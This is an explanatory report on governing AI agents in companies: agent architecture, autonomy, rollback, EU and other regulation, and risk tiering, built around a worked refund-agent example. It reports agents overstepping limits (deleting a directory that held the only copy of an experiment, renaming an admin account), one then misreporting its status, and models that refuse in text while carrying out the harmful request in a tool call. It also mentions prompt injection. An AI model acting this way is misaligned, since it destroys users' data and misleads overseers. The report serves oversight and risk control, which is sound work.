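# Deploying AI agents in companies: controls before launch, rollback and liability

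## What AI agents do in companies and what rolling one back means

An AI agent is software built on a language model that plans and takes actions over several steps towards a goal, using tools. A tool is a function the agent can call to read or change another system, such as a customer database, a payment service or an email account. Companies use agents to handle support requests, correct records and deploy code. The consulting firm Deloitte (2026) interviewed an air carrier whose agents rebook flights and reroute bags, whereas an older chatbot could only have told passengers where to find the rebooking page.

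The deployer is the organisation that uses an agent in its own operations, whether it built the agent or bought it. The supplier is the outside company that provides the model, the agent or the platform it runs on. The deployer decides what the agent may access and has to stop it when something goes wrong, often with only partial knowledge of what the supplier has built.

Estimates of how many large companies run agents depend on what counts as running one. KPMG's *AI Quarterly Q2 2026 Pulse Survey* (2026), which covered 204 US leaders at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, put agent deployment at 53%. In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey's annual survey, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026) found that 40% of organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were "scaling" agents, up from 27% a year before. Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* (2026) reports that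 three-quarters of enterprise leaders say they are adopting agents, but only a small minority have meaningful production use beyond chatbots presented as agents.

Far fewer companies think they have agents under control. About one in five (21%) told Deloitte that they had a mature model for governing them, with features such as clear limits on what an agent can decide alone, live monitoring and a full record of its actions. Deloitte carried out the survey for *The State of AI in the Enterprise* in August and September 2025, so the figure may have changed. In McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), about a third of some 500 organisations reached the third of four maturity levels in agent governance. KPMG, McKinsey and Deloitte each ran their own survey, and all three sell advice on the subject. The samples and questions also differ, so the difference between 53% and 21% does not measure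 the share of companies at risk.

### The parts of an agent

An invented example will make the machinery concrete. A retailer, which does not exist, has an agent that handles refund requests. Its parts are those in IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from the Singapore government body that oversees the information and media industries: a model, instructions, memory, tools, controls and logs. (IMDA also lists planning, which happens mostly inside the model, and the protocols that connect agents to tools and to each other.)

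A customer writes that a $50 kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The software around the model sends the model this message along with the agent's instructions, which set out the retailer's refund policy and the agent's role in ordinary English. The software also includes anything stored in memory about this customer, such as a note about an earlier complaint.

The model only produces text and cannot open a database or move money itself. Some of that text is a structured request to call a tool, such as a request to look up an order number. The surrounding software runs the lookup and returns the result to the model as text confirming that the order exists, the kettle cost $50, and the return period has not expired. The model then produces a second request, to the payment service, with an order number, an amount and a card to credit.

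That request must pass several controls before the refund is paid. Access controls determine whether the agent's account may issue refunds. A guardrail, an automatic check on what the agent is about to do, compares the amount with the price of the order. If the refund exceeds a limit the retailer has set, the agent must wait for a person to approve it. The refund for the kettle passes these checks, the payment service credits the card, and another tool call sends the customer an email. The log records each call, its input, its result and who approved it, and it counts as an audit trail if nobody can alter it afterwards.

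The agent handles 20,000 requests a month and saves $3 on each, or $60,000 a month. It gets 1% of them wrong, and each mistake costs $50, or $10,000 a month in total. The example also assumes that once in 200,000 requests the agent discloses another customer's data, which costs $100,000 each time. The term "serious error" will refer only to this last kind of failure.

At 20,000 requests a month, a serious error occurs every ten months on average. Serious errors therefore also cost an average of $10,000 a month, which brings the agent's average net value to $40,000 a month. In most months the retailer is $50,000 ahead, but in a month with one serious error it is $50,000 behind. The retailer could easily run the agent for half a year without a serious error and conclude that it had nothing to worry about.

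### Action-space and autonomy

How much an agent can do depends on its action-space and its autonomy. Its action-space is the set of actions it can take, which is determined by its tools and what it is allowed to do with them. Its autonomy is how far it decides what to do without human approval. IMDA illustrates the difference with four versions of a software-engineering agent.

| | Smaller action-space | Larger action-space |
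|---|---|---|
| **Less autonomy** | Sees lists of files but needs approval to read any one of them; cannot write to files or use the web | Browses the web, reads and changes files, but with human approval at each step, a fixed procedure, or both |
| **More autonomy** | Searches and reads any file to diagnose a fault; cannot change files or reach outside systems | Browses the web, writes code, runs tests and deploys the result on its own |

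The bottom-left and top-right versions carry different risks and should not be grouped together as "medium risk". The agent that reads freely cannot break the code, but it may show its user a file that user should never have seen. The agent that edits under supervision can break a great deal, and the person clicking "approve" prevents this mainly by paying attention. A company worried about the first agent should look at which files it can reach, while a company worried about the second should look at how well the approvals work.

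Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, blames many failures on companies that do not separate an agent's ability to act from the scope of access they give it. Its own scale nonetheless combines the two. Agents on the bottom two levels can only read, those on the third can make changes if a human approves every action, and those on the fourth act alone. A single scale is convenient for a policy document, but it hides a choice the deployer has at every level above the second. The retailer can make its refund agent safer by removing the email tool, which shrinks the action-space, or by sending more refunds to a person, which reduces autonomy. Removing the email tool closes one route by which customer data could leave the company, while human review of refunds leaves that route open unless the reviewer also reads the emails.

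### Why checks on text are not enough

Companies learned to control language models when the models only produced text for someone to read. They trained or bought models that refuse harmful requests, and they filtered the replies. If a bad answer got through, a person had to act on it before anything happened. McKinsey writes that organisations using agents must contend with systems "doing the wrong thing" as well as saying it.

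A model that refuses a harmful request in conversation may still act on it when given tools. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They gave each model harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, first as plain chat and then with tools available. Of the requests a model refused in chat, between 10% and 52%, depending on the model, led to an unsafe tool call under ordinary prompting. Adding safety reminders to the instructions narrowed the gap in all five models compared with neutral instructions, but did not close it.

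Those percentages don't predict what a company would see with one of the stronger models of late 2026, because the five models tested were small or ageing. The prompts in the tool condition also named the tools, so the wording changed along with the tools on offer. The results of an earlier test are harder to dismiss. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found that all six models they tested sometimes refused a request in text while carrying it out in the accompanying tool call. Even with safety instructions, 219 such cases remained, and a filter that checks only the text would have found a refusal in each one.

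The remedy is to check the tool call itself. Gupta and colleagues scored safety with simple rules that inspect a tool's name and the values passed to it, for instance whether the approval-ticket field is empty. The retailer could write a similar rule that blocks any refund to a card other than the one used to pay for the order.

Checking calls is necessary, but an agent's speed creates another problem. At an even pace, 20,000 requests a month is about 28 an hour, day and night. If a faulty update goes live at six on Friday evening and nobody notices until eight on Monday morning, the agent will have handled about 1,700 requests by then. IMDA points out that oversight struggles to catch unauthorised actions at this speed before they do harm, and that people who have to watch an agent constantly get tired and start to trust it. Many companies could not react quickly even after noticing a problem.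 Deloitte's *North American CFOs cite AI cost-governance gaps in third-quarter 2026 survey* (2026) reports that most organisations would need several business days or longer to pause their use of AI if its costs passed approved limits. Companies would presumably react faster to a data leak than to overspending, but one that has no quick way to pause its AI over costs may well have none for a leak.

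An agent's errors also spread, because it builds each step on the last, whereas a chatbot's error may end with one wrong answer. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) describes how a small early slip, such as a wrong ID, can pass unnoticed through later tools and steps, each of which treats it as correct. If the refund agent gets the wrong customer ID at the first lookup, it finds the wrong order, refunds the wrong card and then perhaps sends an email that contains a stranger's address, which is the most serious of these errors.

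*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 agent runs on coding, computer-use and science tasks. After a first mistake, the agent still completed the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% it never detected the mistake. A step was roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the step before it was wrong. Part of that ratio probably reflects hard tasks, on which an agent would have made repeated mistakes anyway, rather than one mistake causing the next. The more useful finding for a deployer is that recovery depended on the task and on feedback from the environment. Coding agents often recovered because a failing program produces an error message. A refund agent gets much less help, because the payment service returns the same confirmation whether the money went to the right customer or the wrong one.

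A company can undo only some of an agent's actions. It can delete a bad paragraph before anyone reads it or reschedule a meeting that an agent put on the wrong day (an example from IMDA), but it cannot unsend an email to an outside party. Rahman and colleagues found an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find. That directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, so weeks of computation were lost. The benchmark scored the run as a success because the project was built.

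### Four ways to roll back, and what none of them repairs

Rollback means reducing or reversing a deployment. It takes four forms, which differ in how much of the agent stays in service.

Restricting an agent means giving it fewer tools, users or permissions, or requiring more human approval. The retailer might let its agent keep looking up orders and drafting replies while staff issue every refund. Returning to an earlier version keeps the agent's job the same but restores the model, instructions or tools used before a change. This can fix a fault introduced by an update if the old version is still available. If the supplier has withdrawn the older model, the retailer can restore little beyond its own instructions. An old version also doesn't help much if the fault is in the agent's memory and the memory is left unchanged.

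Suspension takes the agent out of service while the company decides whether it returns. Retirement removes it for good, along with its credentials, its memory and its connections to other systems. An unused agent whose password still opens the payment service has not been retired. Gartner predicts that 40% of enterprises will "demote or decommission" autonomous agents by 2027 because of governance gaps they discover only after an incident.

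All four forms change what the agent will do next, but they don't undo what it has already done. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an agent, logged into a chat system as an administrator, renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner". For its remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was waiting for a reply. When the run ended after 22 minutes, the account still had its new name, and someone had to change it back.

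Suppose the retailer suspends its agent on that Monday morning. Request 1,701 is safe, and the 1,700 before it are a separate job. Staff have to work out from the log which of them went wrong, and they should not expect another AI model to do it for them reliably. When Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in a failed run, the best managed it in 26.8% of coding runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. (A small model they trained for the purpose did better.)

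Once staff know which refunds were wrong, they can sometimes take a compensating action, which is a new action that offsets one that cannot be undone. If a refund went to the wrong card, they can charge the money back, provided the card still works and its owner does not object. No compensating action exists for an email that gave a customer a stranger's address. The retailer can tell the stranger and ask the customer to delete the email, but the customer has already read it.

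Stopping an agent can add to the repair work. If the retailer suspends the agent after it pays a refund but before it updates the order record, the system still shows the refund as outstanding, and an employee may pay it again. Retiring the agent immediately also erases its memory, which may be the best evidence of which customers it mixed up. After a serious error, a company will often do better to suspend the agent first, keep its memory and logs, and wait to retire it until the repair is finished.

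## Which laws and official guidance apply

Most government documents written specifically for AI agents are voluntary, and companies that use agents are bound mainly by laws written without agents in mind. A deployer should check whether an official document binds the company and, if so, from what date. For example, suspending an agent after a serious error and keeping its logs is good practice anywhere, and from December 2027 it will also be a legal duty for some agents in the European Union.

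### When the EU AI Act counts an agent as high-risk

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems mainly by their purpose. It applies to companies outside the EU if people use their systems' output there. It divides duties between the deployer and the "provider", the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The supplier of a bought agent is normally its provider. A retailer that builds its own refund agent is both provider and deployer, even if it rents the underlying model.

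The Act has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act*, the definition of an AI system already covers them, though the Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*, reported a warning from the EU lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky that the definition might not capture what agents do autonomously. The definition refers to "outputs" such as content and decisions, and paying a refund is an action. The objection looks weak for the refund agent, because the model's request to the payment service is itself an output.

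Most of the EU AI Act's requirements apply only to high-risk systems. An agent can be high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and that product needs a third-party safety assessment (Annex I). It can also be high-risk if its intended purpose is on a list of uses in eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services (Annex III).

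The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains how to read that list. The list is exhaustive, so an agent whose purpose is not on it is not high-risk under Annex III, even if it handles a lot of money. Human approval does not change the classification, so an agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if a recruiter approves every ranking. The Act exempts some listed systems that do only narrow procedural or preparatory work, but never those that profile people. A company cannot avoid the classification by splitting the work among several agents, because the Commission would assess linked agents that serve a high-risk purpose as one system.

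General-purpose agents are harder to classify. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines from May 2026, an agent would count as high-risk if its supplier markets it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not help if the sales material promotes the excluded use. Even the final guidelines would not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the draft is the best available indication of how regulators will read it.

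A deployer can also make an agent high-risk by changing what it is used for. Suppose the retailer later uses the refund agent it bought to score customers' creditworthiness before offering them loans. Credit scoring for essential services is on the high-risk list, and the draft counts most consumer loans as essential (though not, for example, travel loans). The retailer would then probably become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the heavier duties.

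The original supplier would normally have to hand over documentation, explain known failures and give technical access. It doesn't have to do this if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one. A deployer should check the contract for such a statement before giving an agent a new task.

### Which duties apply now

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, partly because the technical standards were late. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), so guides written before then often give the wrong dates.

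| Date | What applies to agents |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses, such as harmful manipulation; a duty to support staff's AI literacy, which the Omnibus has since softened |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, including for systems that interact with people |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I |

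An agent already in service when the high-risk duties begin is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption may not last long, because companies routinely replace the underlying model or add tools that move money, and either could plausibly count as a significant change.

Waiting for the standards before preparing would also be a mistake. A system that conforms to them is presumed to comply with the law, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one as published, on quality management. The others were still in development.

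### What deployers and providers owe for a high-risk agent

*Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, sets out the deployer's duties. The deployer must use the agent according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. It must also make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative. Before using a high-risk agent in the workplace, an employer must tell the affected workers and their representatives that it will be used. If an agent on the Annex III list makes or helps make decisions about people, the deployer must tell those people that it is being used.

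Article 26 also applies directly to rollback. The deployer must monitor the agent. If the deployer has reason to think that using the agent as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national regulator). The article does not give the deployer the option of keeping the agent running with fewer permissions, although a company might argue that a restriction ends the particular use that created the risk. The duty starts when the deployer has reason to think there may be a risk, so a deployer that waits for proof of harm has probably waited too long.

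The deployer must keep the agent's automatic logs for a period suited to its purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is short for rare failures. The refund agent makes a serious error once every ten months on average. If it were high-risk and the company kept its logs for only six months, the company would more often than not delete the log of one error before the next occurred. The duty covers only logs under the deployer's control, so a company whose supplier holds the logs should secure access to them by contract.

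Article 14 requires providers to make this oversight possible by designing high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them safely. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell the deployers. A provider may therefore have to switch off an agent at short notice, so deployers need a fallback for the agent's work even if they have used it properly.

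Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The law firm Jones Walker (2025) puts the deadlines at two to fifteen days, depending on the incident. A deployer that identifies such an incident must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Under the Commission's draft guidance, as summarised in Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, the provider's reporting duties pass to the deployer if the provider does not answer within 24 hours, so the deployer needs a contact at the provider who is available at weekends.

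Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 as the start dates for incident reporting. Jones Walker gave August 2026, but was writing before the Omnibus. The later dates make more sense because the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply until then.

### Where the Act fits agents badly

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act rests on assumptions that don't hold for agents: that a system has clear boundaries when it enters service, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each duty can be assigned to a clearly defined party. An agent's risks depend heavily on the tools and data the deployer connects to it, which the company that trained the model cannot fully foresee. The deployer knows the setting but usually knows much less about the model.

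Their most specific criticism concerns the performance requirements in Article 15, under which high-risk systems must be accurate, robust and consistent. Accuracy is easy to define for a system that recognises images, because each image has a correct label. It is much harder to define for an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance, where efficiency, fairness and local priorities conflict and no single decision is correct. Gardhouse and colleagues also describe an agent that ran a vending machine for Anthropic, an AI company, and whose results in one setting were a poor guide to its results in another. An improved version performed much better in Anthropic's offices, but the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters.

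The criticism applies less to a refund agent, because most refund requests have a right answer that staff can check against the order, the price and the policy. The larger gap is that the Act's performance rules probably don't apply to such an agent, because handling refunds isn't a high-risk use.

EU institutions have addressed parts of the article's argument, though not in reply to it. The Commission maintains that the existing definitions are sufficient. Gardhouse and colleagues welcome its draft guidelines on general-purpose systems and accept that the Act's duty on suppliers to cooperate, which the Omnibus spells out in more detail, partly addresses the information problem. The Omnibus also names "Agentic AI" in the codes that define which technologies an assessment body may certify. None of this specifies for deployers how accurate an agent must be when its task has no agreed right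 answer.

### Guidance written for agents

Singapore's framework, by contrast, was written for agents from the start. IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May 2026 and updated it on 5 June, after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework is voluntary and is meant for any organisation that deploys agents, whether it builds or buys them.

Its four parts roughly follow the life of a deployment. First, companies should assess and limit the risks in advance, considering what the agent can do, whether its actions can be undone and how much it decides alone. Second, they should make named people accountable, both inside the company and at its suppliers. The third part covers technical controls, testing, gradual release and monitoring. The fourth covers the people who use the agent, who should know what it can do, what data it can reach and what they remain responsible for. Version 1.5 added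 advice on managing changes, because a small change to a complex system can have large effects.

On 1 May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published voluntary joint guidance on adopting agents. It sorts the risks into five categories: excessive privileges, poor design and configuration, unexpected behaviour, failures that spread through connected systems, and unclear accountability. Its most useful advice for a deployer is to put reversibility, resilience and risk containment before efficiency. For the retailer, that could mean giving up part of the $3 it saves on each request so that it can still cancel refunds.

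Australia's addendum on AI agents is narrower because it addresses government agencies. A private company can borrow from it but does not have to follow it unless a government customer writes it into a contract. The same is true of the other two documents. Contracts are probably the most common way voluntary guidance becomes binding on a company.

### The United States and the financial sector

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU AI Act, so deployers have to follow a mix of general law and state AI laws. The federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices covers what an agent tells customers, just as it covers what an employee tells them. State AI laws mostly target particular uses. Since January 2026 Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate, and Texas has banned AI built or deployed with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage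 self-harm. Utah requires businesses to tell consumers that they are interacting with generative AI if they clearly ask.

In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked for draft legislation that would override them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so a deployer should keep complying with each state law unless a court blocks it or Congress overrides it.

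In February 2026, NIST, the federal standards agency, began an initiative on standards for AI agents, including standards for security and for how agents identify themselves to other systems. NIST's standards are voluntary, as is its earlier framework for managing AI risk.

Financial firms face stricter rules, but some apply to agents better than others. US banks treated the regulators' 2011 guidance on model risk as their main reference for testing and controlling models. In April 2026 the regulators replaced it with a version that excludes generative and agentic AI. Banks still have a general duty to manage risk, and they can apply the same methods to an agent, but they can't cite the new guidance as a standard that the agent has met.

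Trading rules are more concrete. A 2017 EU regulation requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. It does not reverse completed trades. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's market access rule requires brokers to have controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits. The same controls apply to an AI agent that trades through such a firm.

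Under the EU AI Act, whether a financial agent counts as high-risk depends on its use. The European Commission would class agents that score a person's credit for a mortgage or price life insurance as high-risk. It would exclude from that category agents that handle health insurance claims or whose main purpose is to detect financial fraud. For a high-risk agent, a bank can meet the Act's monitoring duty by following the governance rules that financial law already imposes on it.

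### What the refund agent triggers

The retailer's agent is almost certainly not high-risk under the EU AI Act. The list of high-risk uses in Annex III does not include deciding whether to refund a customer $50 for a cracked kettle. The closest example in the Commission's draft is an agent that handles complaints about loan decisions, which is not high-risk as long as it does not assess credit. The Act therefore does not require the retailer to keep logs for six months or to suspend the agent when a risk appears.

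The Act does impose some lighter duties. The retailer must take measures to support the AI literacy of staff who work with the agent. The provider must ensure that customers can tell they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The retailer carries this duty directly only if it built the agent. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that the Omnibus did not postpone this duty. Providers must also mark AI-generated text in a machine-readable way, and those with systems on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

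Other EU laws matter more here. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists several that can apply alongside the AI Act, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). If the agent emails one customer's data to another, the retailer must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the leak, unless it is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. If the risk is high, the retailer must also tell the affected customer. The GDPR also limits fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. It is arguable whether refusing a $50 refund qualifies, but letting customers appeal to a person would lower the legal risk.

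Consumer law applies to the agent's ordinary mistakes. The agent gets about 200 requests wrong each month, and some of those mistakes will be refusals. EU law generally gives customers remedies for faulty goods for two years, so refusing a claim for faulty goods only because the shop's own return period has ended may be unlawful.

In Singapore, the binding duties come mainly from data protection and consumer law. The retailer must report a data breach to the regulator within three days of establishing that it is likely to cause significant harm or affects at least 500 people. An email containing only one stranger's address would probably not need to be reported. IMDA's framework adds recommendations but no legal duties.

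| | European Union | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| **Telling customers about the agent** | Required, mainly of the provider | Recommended by IMDA |
| **Training staff** | Measures to support AI literacy required | Recommended by IMDA |
| **Reporting a leak of one customer's data** | Required within 72 hours, unless a risk to anyone's rights is unlikely | Required only if significant harm is likely |
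| **Keeping the agent's logs** | No six-month minimum under the AI Act, because the agent is not high-risk | Logging recommended by IMDA |
| **Suspending the agent when a risk appears** | Not required by Article 26, though data protection law may require the retailer to stop a leak | No AI-specific duty, though data protection law may require the retailer to stop a leak |

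## Deciding which tasks to give an agent and how much freedom it gets

The retailer has to decide for itself how large a refund its agent may pay without asking anyone, because no law sets the limit. To do this, it assesses the risk of each action the agent can take. It estimates how likely the action is to go wrong and how bad the result would be, and judges whether it could undo the action and whether a person could realistically review it. It then assigns each action to a tier, which sets how much freedom the agent has. Finally, it accepts or rejects the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after controls are in place.

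### Scoring each action

The list of an agent's actions should come from its tools, because a job description can group very different actions together. "Handles refunds" covers four: looking up an order, paying money, updating a record and emailing a customer. In *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, Zeltser (2026) recommends setting autonomy separately for each kind of action. In Zeltser's example, an agent that removes phishing emails can safely read every mailbox, but one wrong deletion can permanently destroy a legitimate message.

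For the estimates of severity and likelihood, IMDA gives a list of factors, which it does not claim is complete.

| Factors that raise the impact of an error | Factors that raise its likelihood |
|---|---|
| The field tolerates few errors, or critical processes depend on the agent | The agent chooses its own steps instead of following a set procedure |
| The agent can see sensitive data, especially if it also keeps a lasting memory | The task has many steps or needs careful analysis |
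| It can send data to outside systems or disrupt them | It reads content from outside systems, which may be hostile |
| It can change data as well as read it, or has a wide range of tools | An outside party supplies or runs it, so the deployer sees less of how it works |
| Its actions are hard to reverse, for instance because they create a contract | The system is complex, for instance because several agents interact |

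Outside systems appear in both columns because an agent that can send data out can leak it, and an agent that reads outside text may follow instructions an attacker has planted there (a prompt injection). The refund agent faces both risks because anyone can write to it and it can write back. IMDA suggests tracing how untrusted text could move through the system. The retailer would follow a customer's message from the inbox to the payment request and check what it could change along the way.

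IMDA attaches no weights or thresholds to these factors, so two careful assessors could reach different answers. Reversibility looks easier to standardise. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), sorts agents' actions into twelve classes, mainly by reversibility. It classes reading as having no side effects, internal notes as reversible, messages to customers as hard to reverse, and moving funds as irreversible.

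Using that order to rank the refund agent's risks would mislead the retailer. A refund to the wrong card costs about $50, whereas an email that discloses another customer's data costs $100,000, so the retailer needs to score severity separately from reversibility.

Whether a person can review an action depends largely on how long the review takes. Checking 20,000 emails a month at one minute each would take about 333 hours, or roughly two full-time jobs. Reviewers would also have to open each order to notice that an address belonged to somebody else.

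The retailer's assessment might look like this:

| Action | Worst likely mistake | Can the retailer undo it? | Could a person review each one? | Freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Opens the wrong customer's record | Yes, if nothing has yet left the system | No, there are too many | Acts alone |
| Update the order record | Marks an unpaid refund as paid | Yes | No, but staff can check a sample | Acts alone |
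| Pay a refund | Credits the wrong card | Sometimes | Only the larger ones | Acts alone up to a limit, then needs approval |
| Email the customer | Discloses another customer's data | No | Only at great cost | May not write its own emails |

### Three tiers for IT tickets

Dayos, a Singapore company that sells software for automating back-office work, took similar steps with its own IT requests, and IMDA published the case. Before launch, Dayos scored every type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether the action could be reversed, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then used the scores to assign each type of ticket to a tier.

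| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1.** Low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Proposes a solution, adjusts it until the user is satisfied and closes the ticket without an engineer. A reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
| **2.** Moderate severity, partially reversible | 30% | Updates to the chart of accounts, failed connections between systems | Finds the probable cause and proposes a fix, which a qualified engineer must approve before anything runs |
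| **3.** High severity, limited reversibility | 10% | Production deployments, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing. Staff handle these tickets |

Dayos judged it too risky for now to let the agent propose Tier 3 changes, even for an engineer to approve. It will reconsider specific actions as safeguards improve.

The boundaries between the tiers in the table are not always clear. Granting an access request changes somebody's permissions, yet access requests are in Tier 1 and permission changes are in Tier 3. Password resets are also only partly reversible. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, Dayos can reset it again but cannot take back what the impostor has already read.

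The agent also decides how urgent and complex each ticket is. If it mistakes a Tier 3 ticket for a Tier 1 ticket, the tier system offers no protection unless the agent also lacks permission to make the change.

A retailer could not use the Tier 1 procedure to handle refunds. An employee whose password still doesn't work has good reason to say so, but a customer who is refunded too much may confirm that the problem is solved.

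According to IMDA, Dayos retired its old ticketing system in 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence costs. Dayos (2026) used the case in a press release to advertise Hero, the platform it built the agent on. Neither account gives an error rate. The automation figure is also uncertain, because IMDA puts 60% of all tickets in the fully automated tier, while Vietnam Investment Review's *Dayos launches Athena as Oracle, Workday AMS replacement* reports that the agent resolves 60% of Tier 1 tickets. If both figures are right, the agent resolves only 36% of all tickets by itself. The case is a good model for sorting tasks but weak evidence that the sorting prevents harm.

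### Grading whole agents

Dayos assigned tiers to types of work, so the same agent has more freedom on some tickets than on others. Gartner assigns each agent a single level and adds controls as the level rises.

| Gartner's level | What the agent does | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Observe** | Reads defined sources and shows results only to the user who asked | Limited data access, user login, usage logs, basic testing |
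| **2. Advise** | Drafts and recommends, while people carry out every action | Level 1 controls, accuracy tests, training in how far to rely on the output |
| **3. Act with approval** | Acts after a person has approved each action | Strong security testing, clear approval procedures with an audit trail, incident procedures for agents |
| **4. Act autonomously** | Acts alone within set limits, while people review exceptions, logs and overall results | Continuous monitoring, enforced limits, fast rollback, circuit breakers, a clear owner |

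On this scale, the Dayos agent is at Level 4 when it resets passwords and at Level 3 when it repairs a failed connection. If Dayos had to choose one level for the agent, Level 4 would be safer, because the controls have to suit the task in which the agent has the most freedom.

The pharmaceutical company MSD, which has 75,000 employees, uses five levels of agency to decide how much scrutiny a proposed agent gets. In IMDA's account, the levels take into account what the agent may do, what data it can see and how closely people oversee it. Agents at the lower levels go through a quick review, and those in the middle go through an AI impact assessment. Higher levels require a review of how the agent fits into the company's systems, with testing where appropriate. Before MSD allows the highest levels, it is building software that checks agents' actions against company policy while they run. (It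 treats suppliers' agents separately and by default confines them to the suppliers' own products.)

A company with hundreds of agents needs something like MSD's levels to decide which proposals deserve its experts' time. It then needs something like Dayos's tiers to decide what each agent it has chosen may do day to day.

### Uniform controls and the cost of finer ones

Gartner argues that applying the same controls to every agent will fail. Strict controls hold back simple agents, which slows projects and encourages staff to build their own agents without approval, while loose controls leave the more autonomous agents with too little oversight, which raises operational, security and compliance risks.

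The argument is plausible, although Gartner gives no figures on how often either failure happens. Many companies seem to favour a uniform rule. In a KPMG survey covered by Cybersecurity Dive, nearly 60% of businesses planned to have employees validate every agent output. Checking everything would be excessive for an agent that summarises meetings, and hard to sustain for the refund agent, which handles 20,000 requests a month. In the same survey, 43% had defined high-risk uses in which agents may not act alone, which is in effect a two-tier scheme.

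More tiers mean more chances to put an agent in the wrong one. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, score agents from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as reversibility and data sensitivity. A single 3 makes the agent high-risk, even if its average score is low. One of their examples, a system that advises on decisions using regulated data, averages 1.42 but is in the top tier because of its data.

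Another of their examples shows how easily an agent can be given the wrong score. Their scoring guide gives a 3 to any agent with full authority to execute transactions and a 1 to an agent that can only read or advise. Yet they give their typical transaction agent, which they describe as executing purchases and payments, a 1 for authority and rate it medium-risk. Under the guide's wording, both this agent and the refund agent should probably be high-risk. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring is subjective.

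They also discuss the objection that their rule is too restrictive, and reply that low risks should never offset a high one and that finding high risks early lets developers add safeguards. But their examples partly support the objection. The rule rates four of seven typical agents as high-risk, three as medium-risk and none as low-risk. Even a tool that only suggests code to a programmer is medium-risk. A company with these results would again apply nearly the same controls to every agent, but with more paperwork. One high score should trigger a control for that particular risk, but need not trigger every control on the list.

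A tier that was right at launch can also become wrong later. Hsu and colleagues point out that an agent can exceed its intended limits without anybody deciding that it should. This can happen when a supplier updates the model, a team adds a tool, or staff start approving every request without reading it. In that last case, Hsu and colleagues would class the agent by the evidence in the approval log, even if the settings still require approval. They would normally treat an assessment as void after a change such as a new use, a more consequential type of action or the loss of a critical control.

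This works only if somebody notices the change. Zeltser proposes giving each grant of autonomy an expiry date, a named person who answers for the agent, and a list of events that trigger a new review. Reviewing the grant when it expires catches changes that nobody reported. It also creates work, and a manager with 80 renewals due in the same week will probably approve them all. Short expiry periods make most sense for agents that can do something expensive or irreversible.

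### What the refund agent is worth

Once the retailer has assigned the tiers, it can ask whether the remaining risk is worth taking. By its own figures, it saves $60,000 a month and loses $10,000 to ordinary errors and an expected $10,000 to serious ones, for a net saving of $40,000.

These figures are not equally reliable. The agent makes about 200 ordinary errors a month, so staff can estimate that rate fairly well by checking a few hundred refunds. The rate of serious errors, one in 200,000 requests, is little more than a guess before launch, and the result depends heavily on it.

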